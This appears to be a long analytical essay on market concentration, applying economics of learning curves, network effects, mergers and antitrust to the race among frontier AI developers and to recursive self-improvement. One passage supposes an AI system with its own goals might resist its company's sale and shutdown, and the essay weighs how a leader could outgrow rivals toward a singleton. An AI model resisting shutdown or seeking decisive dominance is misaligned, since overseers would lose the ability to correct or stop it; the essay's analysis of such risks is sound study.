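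Many markets meet the first condition because a leader can apply an improvement to more sales. If a firm sells 60 units, reducing its cost per unit by 1 is worth 60, while the same reduction is worth only 30 to a firm that sells 30. The third condition often fails, because a leader may have used up the easy improvements while its followers can copy them. Jovanovic and MacDonald argue that inequality in technology encourages imitation, since followers gain more from copying when they are further behind.

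Athey and Schmutzler point out that if the benefits of investment wear off quickly, firms' market shares may become more equal even though the leader invests more every year. Their results are less clear when more than two firms compete and they plan far ahead. Followers can also benefit when customers find it expensive to change suppliers. In a model by Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer (1992), the leader charges its existing customers high prices, so the smaller firm wins more of the new ones.

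### Learning curves and network effects

With a learning curve, production becomes cheaper as a firm gains experience. Suppose the cost of building an aircraft falls by 20 per cent each time a firm doubles the number it has built. A firm that has built 400 aircraft will then have costs 36 per cent lower than those of a firm that has built 100. But if each firm builds another 1,000, the difference shrinks to less than 8 per cent. The leader keeps its full advantage only if it keeps selling four times as many aircraft as its rival.

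Athey and Schmutzler found that learning favours the leader most in its early stages, before the leader has used up most of the savings. New generations of technology can also make old experience less useful. Athey and Schmutzler cite studies of semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft in which lagging firms invested heavily and took the lead.

Network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it. People bought VHS video recorders partly because shops had more films on VHS, and shops stocked more VHS films because more people had the recorders. This can tip a market, meaning a small lead grows until nearly everyone uses the same product.

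A simple model shows when a market tips. Let *b* be the benefit of using a product that everyone else uses, and let *t* be the strongest preference anyone has for one of two products for other reasons. If preferences are evenly spread and one product has a share *s* of the market, its share in the next round will be

½ + (*b*/*t*) × (*s* − ½)

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose one product happens to reach 60 per cent. If *b* is half of *t*, its share will fall to 55 per cent and then to 52.5 per cent, so the market returns to an even split. If *b* is twice *t*, its share will rise to 70 per cent, then 90 per cent, then 100 per cent. The market tips when the benefit of joining the majority is greater than the strongest individual preference.

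Compatibility between products can keep a market from ending with one firm. People with different email providers can write to one another, so nobody has to join the largest provider. People who can easily use two products at once also have less reason to abandon the smaller one.

### Internet search and passenger aircraft

Google began as one of many search engines in 1998. A United States federal court found that by 2020 Google handled about 89 per cent of American searches and Microsoft's Bing about 6 per cent. Google can improve its results by studying what users search for and which links they choose. More users help it do this, even though people do not usually care how many others use their search engine. The court found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. Google can also serve another user at almost no extra cost, so it never had to turn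 people away.

Google also paid companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers, spending more than $26 billion in 2021. In 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally used such agreements to maintain its monopoly. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Google's dominance came from a better product, how much from its data, and how much from the payments.

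Boeing and Airbus have both survived in large passenger aircraft, a market that might seem even more likely to end up with one producer. Developing a new model can cost more than $10 billion, and experience makes production much cheaper. Lockheed stopped making passenger aircraft in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. But Airbus, which European governments had supported since 1970, overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003, and each company has led at different times since.

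One reason Boeing and Airbus have both survived is that factories can build only a limited number of aircraft a year. An airline that doesn't want to wait years may have to buy from whichever company has space in its schedule. Airlines also get better prices when there are two suppliers. But Airbus might never have survived its first decades without government loans, so its success is better evidence that a strong outsider, such as a government, can preserve competition than that competition lasts without help. Even with this support, the market has had only two main producers since 1997.

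### How long do leading firms stay ahead?

A firm's twenty years as industry leader are hard to judge without knowing how long a leader would last by chance. *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) compared 45 Japanese industries with a model in which market shares drift at random. Leaders last surprisingly long even in the model, because a firm that gets well ahead by luck needs a lot of bad luck to lose its lead.

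In one comparison, the second-largest firm overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 of the 45 industries. The random model predicted 14.7, with a 95 per cent range from 9.4 to 18.9. The result was within that range, but when Sutton repeated the comparison from four different starting years, two of the results fell outside it. In the published version of the study (2007), Sutton concluded that leaders in at least some industries last longer than the random model predicts.

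These industries' histories suggest that fast imitation can protect a leader. Japanese margarine companies introduced many new varieties, but their rivals copied the successful ones immediately and market shares hardly changed. But when Asahi introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, its rivals responded slowly, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second. The top two pocket calculator makers both increased their spending on innovation and pulled away from the rest.

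Being first to sell a new kind of product seems to give a weaker advantage. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that 47 per cent of pioneers failed and that pioneers' average market share was only 10 per cent. Early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Golder later studied 100 categories and found that in 23 of them, the brand that led in 1923 still led in 1997.

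A group of large firms can remain dominant even if its members change rank. According to figures that the economist Kiedaisch cites, American firms that were among the top 200 spenders on research in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's spending in 2003.

Large firms have also gained market share in the United States. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' average share of sales rose from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing industries and from about 15 to 30 per cent in retail. Autor and colleagues argue that more productive firms gained customers from less productive ones. The increase was substantial, but most of these industries remained far from monopoly.

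### Merger and antitrust law

Firms can also create a monopoly by merging. Suppose three identical firms have no production costs and sell a product whose price is 100 minus the total number of units they produce. If they compete, each produces 25 units and earns 625, for a total of 1,875. A monopoly would produce 50 units and earn 2,500, so the three firms could earn 625 more in total by merging.

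The three firms may still find it hard to agree to merge. If only two of them merge, the market will have two equal firms that each earn about 1,111. That is less than the 1,250 the merging firms earned in total before, while the third firm's profit rises from 625 to 1,111. Each firm would therefore like the other two to merge without it. This resembles buck-passing among states, except that here free-riding helps to prevent dominance. The free-rider problem is weaker when a merger also reduces costs, or when a buyer can make an offer that takes effect only if every rival accepts.

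John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil overcame such problems in the 1870s. It bought many of its competitors, often after pressuring them with its low railway rates, and controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by around 1880. In 1911 the United States Supreme Court upheld an order that broke it into 34 companies.

Antitrust law lets governments prevent or undo monopolies. Under American law, authorities can block a merger that may substantially reduce competition, and courts can punish a firm that uses unfair methods to exclude its rivals. The European Commission allowed Boeing to buy McDonnell Douglas only after Boeing agreed not to enforce contracts that made it the exclusive supplier to three American airlines for twenty years.

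The law is less effective when a firm outgrows its rivals. American law allows a monopoly gained through a better product or lower costs. Antitrust cases can also take so long that the market changes before they end. The American government sued Google in October 2020, and the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. It then prohibited exclusive agreements and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

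Antitrust law can even reduce the number of firms. Price competition in British manufacturing became tougher after the government abolished cartels, in which firms had agreed to keep prices high. *Price Competition and Market Structure* (George Symeonidis, 1999) found that this tougher competition increased concentration between 1958 and 1977. The theory of entry predicts this result because when margins fall, each firm needs more sales to cover its fixed costs, which leaves room for fewer firms. A government that wants many independent firms may therefore have to control mergers as well as cartels.

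An antitrust authority can act against a company without first persuading its competitors to help, and the company will usually obey because the government has police and courts. States have no such authority above them, so they must rely on coalitions, which are prone to free-riding. Antitrust enforcement depends on the government remaining stronger than the company and wanting to preserve competition. A government that wants a single national champion may encourage mergers that another government would block.

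### Why firms surrender more easily than states

Waltz compared the balance of power to a market, but firms do not value their independence as states do. A firm's owners may gladly sell it to a rival if the price is high enough. A government can rarely sell its country's independence, and its citizens would probably fight to keep it. The premise that every member wants to survive is therefore much weaker for firms, and we should expect them to balance less often.

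Rival firms sometimes work together against a leader. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, Google joined with phone makers and network operators to promote Android as an alternative. Customers can also support a second supplier. In the early 1980s IBM wanted more than one source of processors for its personal computers, so Intel let a competitor, AMD, make Intel-designed chips. IBM acted more like an outside power supporting the weaker side than like a member of an alliance of threatened rivals.

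Failure is also less final for a firm than for a state. When a company goes bankrupt, its employees can join other companies or start new ones, and its competitors may buy its factories. When a state conquers its neighbour, it may take its land, people and tax revenue all at once and prevent anyone from founding a new state there. A monopolist usually can't stop its former employees from competing with it, at least where the law limits non-compete agreements. A market can therefore recover from monopoly more easily than a state system can from conquest.

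Governments also keep firms from attacking one another, so a company far behind in sales can spend years developing a better product, as Airbus did. If firms had to defend themselves, a leader could attack a promising competitor while it was still small, which would make entering the market much more dangerous.

AI companies share these features with other firms, but AI systems with goals of their own might not. Shareholders may sell their company for a good price and let the buyer shut down its AI system. The system would gain nothing unless it could use the money to pursue its goals, so it might resist the sale as a state would resist annexation.

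## How concentrated is frontier AI now, and how fast do followers catch up?

In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. In August, at least five other companies, three of them Chinese, were about four to six months behind the leading models. Computing power is much more concentrated. Most of it is in the United States, and the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

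The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), explained how the AI industry could be fiercely competitive today and still become concentrated later. A company with many customers can spread the high cost of training a model over all of them. The same model can also do many kinds of work, which helps a company that succeeds in one market enter others. Korinek and Vipra worried that one developer might come to dominate the market, and that companies that also own chips, data centres or popular software might use them to shut out rivals.

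### The leading models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with OpenAI's GPT-5 set at 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a 7-point gap is about six months of progress.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, soon reported that it had scored a record 174. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the usual rate, but on 17 November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

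Epoch's earlier trend would have put the record at about 168 in mid-November, so the score of 174 came about five months early. Changes in the scale may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that adding new results can shift the scores of models that have not changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* originally gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its November score.

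The best model also depends on the kind of work. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but thought it was bad at software engineering.

Most models have led only briefly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Companies can stay ahead longer by replacing their own models. Thirteen models in turn took the top score between September 2024 and June 2026, but the leading company changed only five times. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen. Google took the lead twice and lost it to OpenAI both times, after 16 and 23 days.

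### The companies behind them

For nearly a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, no other company's model scored as high. Anthropic passed GPT-4 in February 2024, and Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had done so by September.

By August 2026, more companies were near the top. The table uses Epoch AI's scores through mid-August. The last column gives each company's lag, the time between its model and the first model from any company to reach the same score.

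| Company | Country | Best model | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6 |
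| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16 |

Small differences in this table mean little because most scores are uncertain by two or three points either way. Google's position partly reflects its release schedule, since its summer releases were smaller "Flash" models. Still, eight companies are within about seven points of one another, whereas in 2023 OpenAI was alone at the frontier.

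Sutton's theory of rising entry costs predicts only a few companies at the very top, which is how Gul (2026) describes the American side in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. In China, Gul counts dozens of companies that build competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. Within a year of their first release, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because many customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

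### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model to lead Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with a range from four to 14 months. We can see how the lag has changed by asking how long it took for a Chinese model to pass each of several American leaders:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to pass its score | Released | Months |
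|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |

Chinese developers caught up much faster after GPT-4, but the time they take to catch up has since stayed at seven or eight months. Kimi K3's lag is only four months in the earlier table because that table counts back from the Chinese model to the first American model with the same score. This measures the lag just after a major Chinese release, when it is shortest. A month earlier, the best Chinese model scored more than three points lower.

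CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026. Epoch's scores give the same figure.

Kimi K3 made a much stronger impression in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks, such as developing ways to exploit software flaws.

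Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and OpenAI has released the weights of some of its weaker models. The lag for open-weight models is therefore a separate measurement from the lag for Chinese models.

SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, until July 2024, but that DeepSeek V3 nearly equalled GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, for the first months of 2026. An 8-point gain normally takes nearly seven months, so a gap in points only roughly indicates the delay.

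Other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to the public tests, and Epoch notes some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. For cyber capabilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October.

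These estimates all predate Fable 5.2. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its June figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. A percentage of an arbitrary scale is a poor measure of how hard a gap is to close. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 is only 22 per cent below Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic released Fable 5 more than three years later.

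### The gap between unreleased models

Developers can test and use a model internally for months before they sell it. Public scores therefore compare only released models, and a leading company's strongest model may be well ahead of them. Tech Jack Solutions makes this point about the four-month estimate in its summary of Epoch's study of open-weight models.

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a follower finishes an equally good model in September and releases it in October. The public lag is four months, but the follower reached that capability eight months after the leader. The real lag is longer than the public one only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. That seems likely when the follower is an open-weight developer, which needs attention and customers and has less to lose by publishing quickly, but outsiders cannot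 easily check.

A developer with a dangerous lead might also prefer to keep it secret, so the public figures are least reliable in the case that matters most to people who expect a sudden takeover.

### Chips and money

The United States leads by much more in computing power than in model quality. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 per cent in May 2025, against 15 per cent for China. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). This comparison exaggerates the gap in total funding because it excludes Chinese government funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion between 2000 and 2023.

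Followers can nevertheless get similar results with far less computing. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored about two points lower. By the same estimates, xAI used more than eighty times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch considers its figures for the two American models speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Kimi K2.5 took much less computing to train. Its developers could use better techniques and did not have to pay for the leaders' failed experiments.

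Computing power still matters after training. A country with an equally good model but a fifth of the chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of it. If national power comes to depend on how many AI workers a country can employ, the American lead will be larger than a lag of a few months suggests.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Caixin Global reports that the United States has 5,427 AI data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but that their advanced chips depend entirely on factories in Taiwan. As long as those factories sell to many buyers, they help several developers survive, but a government that controlled them could supply some developers and cut off the others. China is trying to avoid this dependence, and Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

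Investors have also funded companies that are behind. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but its market value was about $65 billion in July 2026. Such companies can keep competing without profits as long as investors expect them to catch up or find a market of their own.

### How techniques reach followers

Employees who leave the leading companies take a lot of knowledge to rivals. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Published research spreads techniques more widely. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Companies have since become more secretive. For example, OpenAI did not disclose how it built GPT-4.

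Secrecy may not delay rivals for long once they know something is possible. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model to reason through problems. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later and published its method.

A follower can also learn from a leader's model through distillation, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. The follower sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

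Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the American government wants to justify restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their own research.

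If distillation were the main reason Chinese models stay close behind American ones, the gap should widen when American companies detect and block it. The next year may therefore be a fairly good test, although tighter chip controls could also widen the gap. A company can only distil a model it can use, so a leader could deny its rivals this way of catching up by keeping its best model for internal work, though it would lose sales.

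Theft could close a gap faster than any of these, because someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would have to steal again to keep up with later versions.

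### Mergers and departures

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed the AI developer xAI in February 2026. It later bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). Neither purchase reduced the number of leading developers, and xAI kept releasing new models. The Cursor purchase is closer to Korinek and Vipra's second worry, because Cursor had let programmers choose among models from several companies and now belongs to one of those companies.

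A hiring deal can remove a competitor from frontier AI even if the company continues to exist and is never formally taken over. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and Inflection switched from building leading models to selling software to businesses.

Investment also ties some of the rivals together. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips and computing power, while Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and sells models of its own. Anthropic and Google still compete hard for customers, but they are less independent of each other than two states leading opposing alliances.

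### Is the close race evidence that rivalry will last?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who thinks a world of several powerful AIs is more likely than a singleton, warns against concluding from the current close race that no company can get far enough ahead to dominate. When OpenAI was clearly ahead, most writers on the subject expected one winner. More of them expect lasting competition now that several companies are close together. Yet the single-winner view also predicts a close race at this stage. If investors and governments believe that the first to build a sufficiently advanced AI will keep its advantage forever, they have a strong reason to fund another competitor. The race could stay close until one company suddenly pulled away.

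Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that rivalry will last and that one system will eventually win. They put the chance of a close race in 2026 at 90 per cent if rivalry will last and 80 per cent if one system will win. Seeing a close race should raise their confidence in lasting rivalry only from 50 to about 53 per cent, because a close race was likely either way. How far followers lag over the next few years will be more informative, especially if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors.

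A leader that wants to disable or outgrow its rivals has to do so before they match its capability, and Millidge argues that a smaller gap leaves it less time. On this view, a company with no hope of winning may still help prevent a singleton by staying close behind. But a close follower also puts pressure on the leader to move quickly, and Millidge expects safety to suffer if developers believe that only the first of them will matter.

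## Could a small lead in AI grow into an unbeatable one?

A small lead in AI could become unbeatable if more capable systems improve faster and rivals cannot copy the improvements. If doubling a system's capability more than doubles its speed of improvement, the leader's relative advantage grows. If the speed exactly doubles, the advantage stays the same, and if it less than doubles, the advantage shrinks.

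### What happens to a 10 per cent lead

Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.1 and a follower has 1. Neither learns from the other, and each one's speed of improvement (d*x*/d*t*) depends in the same way on its capability (*x*).

Under the rule d*x*/d*t* = *x*, the leader and the follower both grow exponentially. At time *t* the leader has 1.1*e*ᵗ and the follower has *e*ᵗ, so the leader is always 10 per cent ahead.

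Under d*x*/d*t* = *x*², a system that starts at *x*₀ reaches *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*) at time *t*. By *t* = 0.9, a follower that started at 1 has reached 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, while a leader that started at 1.1 has reached 1.1/(1 − 0.99), or 110. The leader's value goes to infinity at about *t* = 0.91, so the formula must stop describing any real system before then.

Under d*x*/d*t* = √*x*, a system that starts at *x*₀ reaches (√*x*₀ + *t*/2)² at time *t*. By *t* = 10 the leader is only about 2 per cent ahead, although the absolute gap has grown from 0.1 to about 0.6.

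| Rule | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d*x*/d*t* = *x* | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.1 |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x*² | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| d*x*/d*t* = √*x* | 10 | 36.6 | 36 | 1.02 |

In each of the three cases, the follower retraces the leader's path with a constant delay of between 0.09 and 0.1 units of time, depending on the case. That would be about a year if one unit were ten years. The cases differ in how much the leader gains during that year.

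A three-month lag therefore matters little when progress is slow and a lot when it is fast. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.19 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable.

Faster progress widens the gap only if the leader speeds up first. Suppose each company's AI doubles in capability every year until it reaches a certain level, then every month. If the leader reaches that level three months before the follower, its capability doubles three times before the follower speeds up. If new tools instead speed up both companies on the same day, the leader remains 1.19 times as capable as the follower, but its lead in time shrinks from three months to about a week.

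In the Industrial Revolution, economic growth sped up in some countries long before it did in others. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

If a leader and its rivals progress exponentially at the same rate, the absolute gap between them widens but the ratio stays the same. For the ratio to grow, progress must be faster than exponential, or the leader must speed up before its rivals do. This corrects a common argument, presented in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that once AI does its own research, progress will compound exponentially and any gap can only grow. The same paper quotes an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent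 cycles". In August 2026, several companies were still within about six months of the leaders.

Ratios also depend on the scale. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's odds of winning. A program whose rating rises steadily is also improving its odds exponentially, and neither description is more correct. Measuring the lead as a lag in time avoids this problem, because the follower reaches the leader's earlier level at the same time on every scale.

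### Does AI speed up AI research enough?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this would cause an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI able to improve its own design could go from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which companies would sell and copy, so no single project would outrun the rest of the world.

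Economists have since tried to express the disagreement in numbers. Ord describes a model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so making AI twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers. Its efficiency, *A*, then grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

Here *k* is a constant and λ measures how much extra researchers help. λ would be 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubled the rate of progress, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.3 and the leader's relative advantage grows. If λ stays at 0.7 but β is 0.9, *r* is 0.8 and that advantage shrinks.

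Both sets of numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a modest disagreement about β can reverse the forecast. Real measurements of AI progress are rough, so if *r* is close to 1, we may not know whether it is above or below 1. The model also covers only efficiency, and an AI that ran a thousand times more efficiently would not necessarily understand anything new.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Tobias Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, draws on estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software had recently been improving at a rate of one doubling every six months, and thought automated research could plausibly make progress three to six times as fast. If only the leader's research were automated at first, a rival three months behind could trail by a factor of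 2.8 to 8, rather than the previous 1.4.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that Bostrom overlooked the possibility that an AI becomes harder to improve as it becomes more intelligent. If the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows linearly. A 10 per cent lead then shrinks to 1 per cent by the time the follower has become ten times as intelligent.

Beren Millidge also thinks the returns are probably diminishing. Developers have to multiply their training resources again and again to get equal reductions in a model's errors. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate, even though the number of people working on them has grown rapidly. Millidge offers Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, as a possible exception, but Ord points out that it too has required more and more labour and capital.

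### How long does each improvement take?

An AI that designs a better successor still has to wait for that successor to be trained. Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. If generation time has a minimum above zero, capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large each improvement is.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the opposite possibility in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and by the end of the fourth year they have completed infinitely many. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take three years and nine months, and speed then doubles every three months, which is very fast but only exponential.

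The time it takes to produce each new generation of AI matters to rivals mainly in comparison with how far behind the follower is. Millidge notes that training a new model commonly takes three to six months. If each generation doubles capability and takes six months, a follower three months behind is never more than one generation behind. If each generation takes two weeks instead, the same follower is about six generations behind, and the leader is about 64 times as capable.

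Some improvements don't require a new model. In seconds, an AI can rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, and it may come to learn new skills as it works. Ord expects these quick improvements to run out unless the underlying model also improves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger improvement doesn't necessarily shorten the next round of improvement, and that checking each new system may take more resources.

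Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably pass through several phases. Progress would accelerate as machines replaced people in research, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off near some limit. During the acceleration, a leader would pull further ahead of a follower a few months behind. During the exponential phase, the ratio between their capabilities would stay constant, and once the leader levelled off, the follower would start to catch up. The lead would then be decisive only if the leader had already used it to secure something lasting, or if better chips or methods gave the leader a higher limit.

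### The evidence in 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. In one internal test, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

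In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role. That bias could explain the whole rise only if it had grown enormously in six months.

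AI does not make research much faster by leading a quarter of the work. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and now took none, the remaining tasks would still take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI reduced 90 per cent of the original time to nothing, research would be ten times as fast. The lower figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

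Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A few weeks later, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

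These statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic. Either way, Google's experience suggests that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how fast a laboratory is improving.

Forecasts differ widely. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company is working to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence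 explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July that self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion.

### Chips, power and experiments

In the most extreme scenario Anthropic has published, AI fully automates its own development and only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That limit could still be severe, because even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas and electricity to run those chips. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A rival a few months behind would have plenty of time to catch up while the leader waited for new factories or data centres.

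Physical experiments may be slower still. An AI can suggest a new material in a second, but somebody has to make it and see whether it cracks after a year of use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that sceptics expect procurement and production to slow even brilliant ideas. These delays make it harder to turn a lead in AI into a lead in weapons or industry, but have less effect on progress in AI software.

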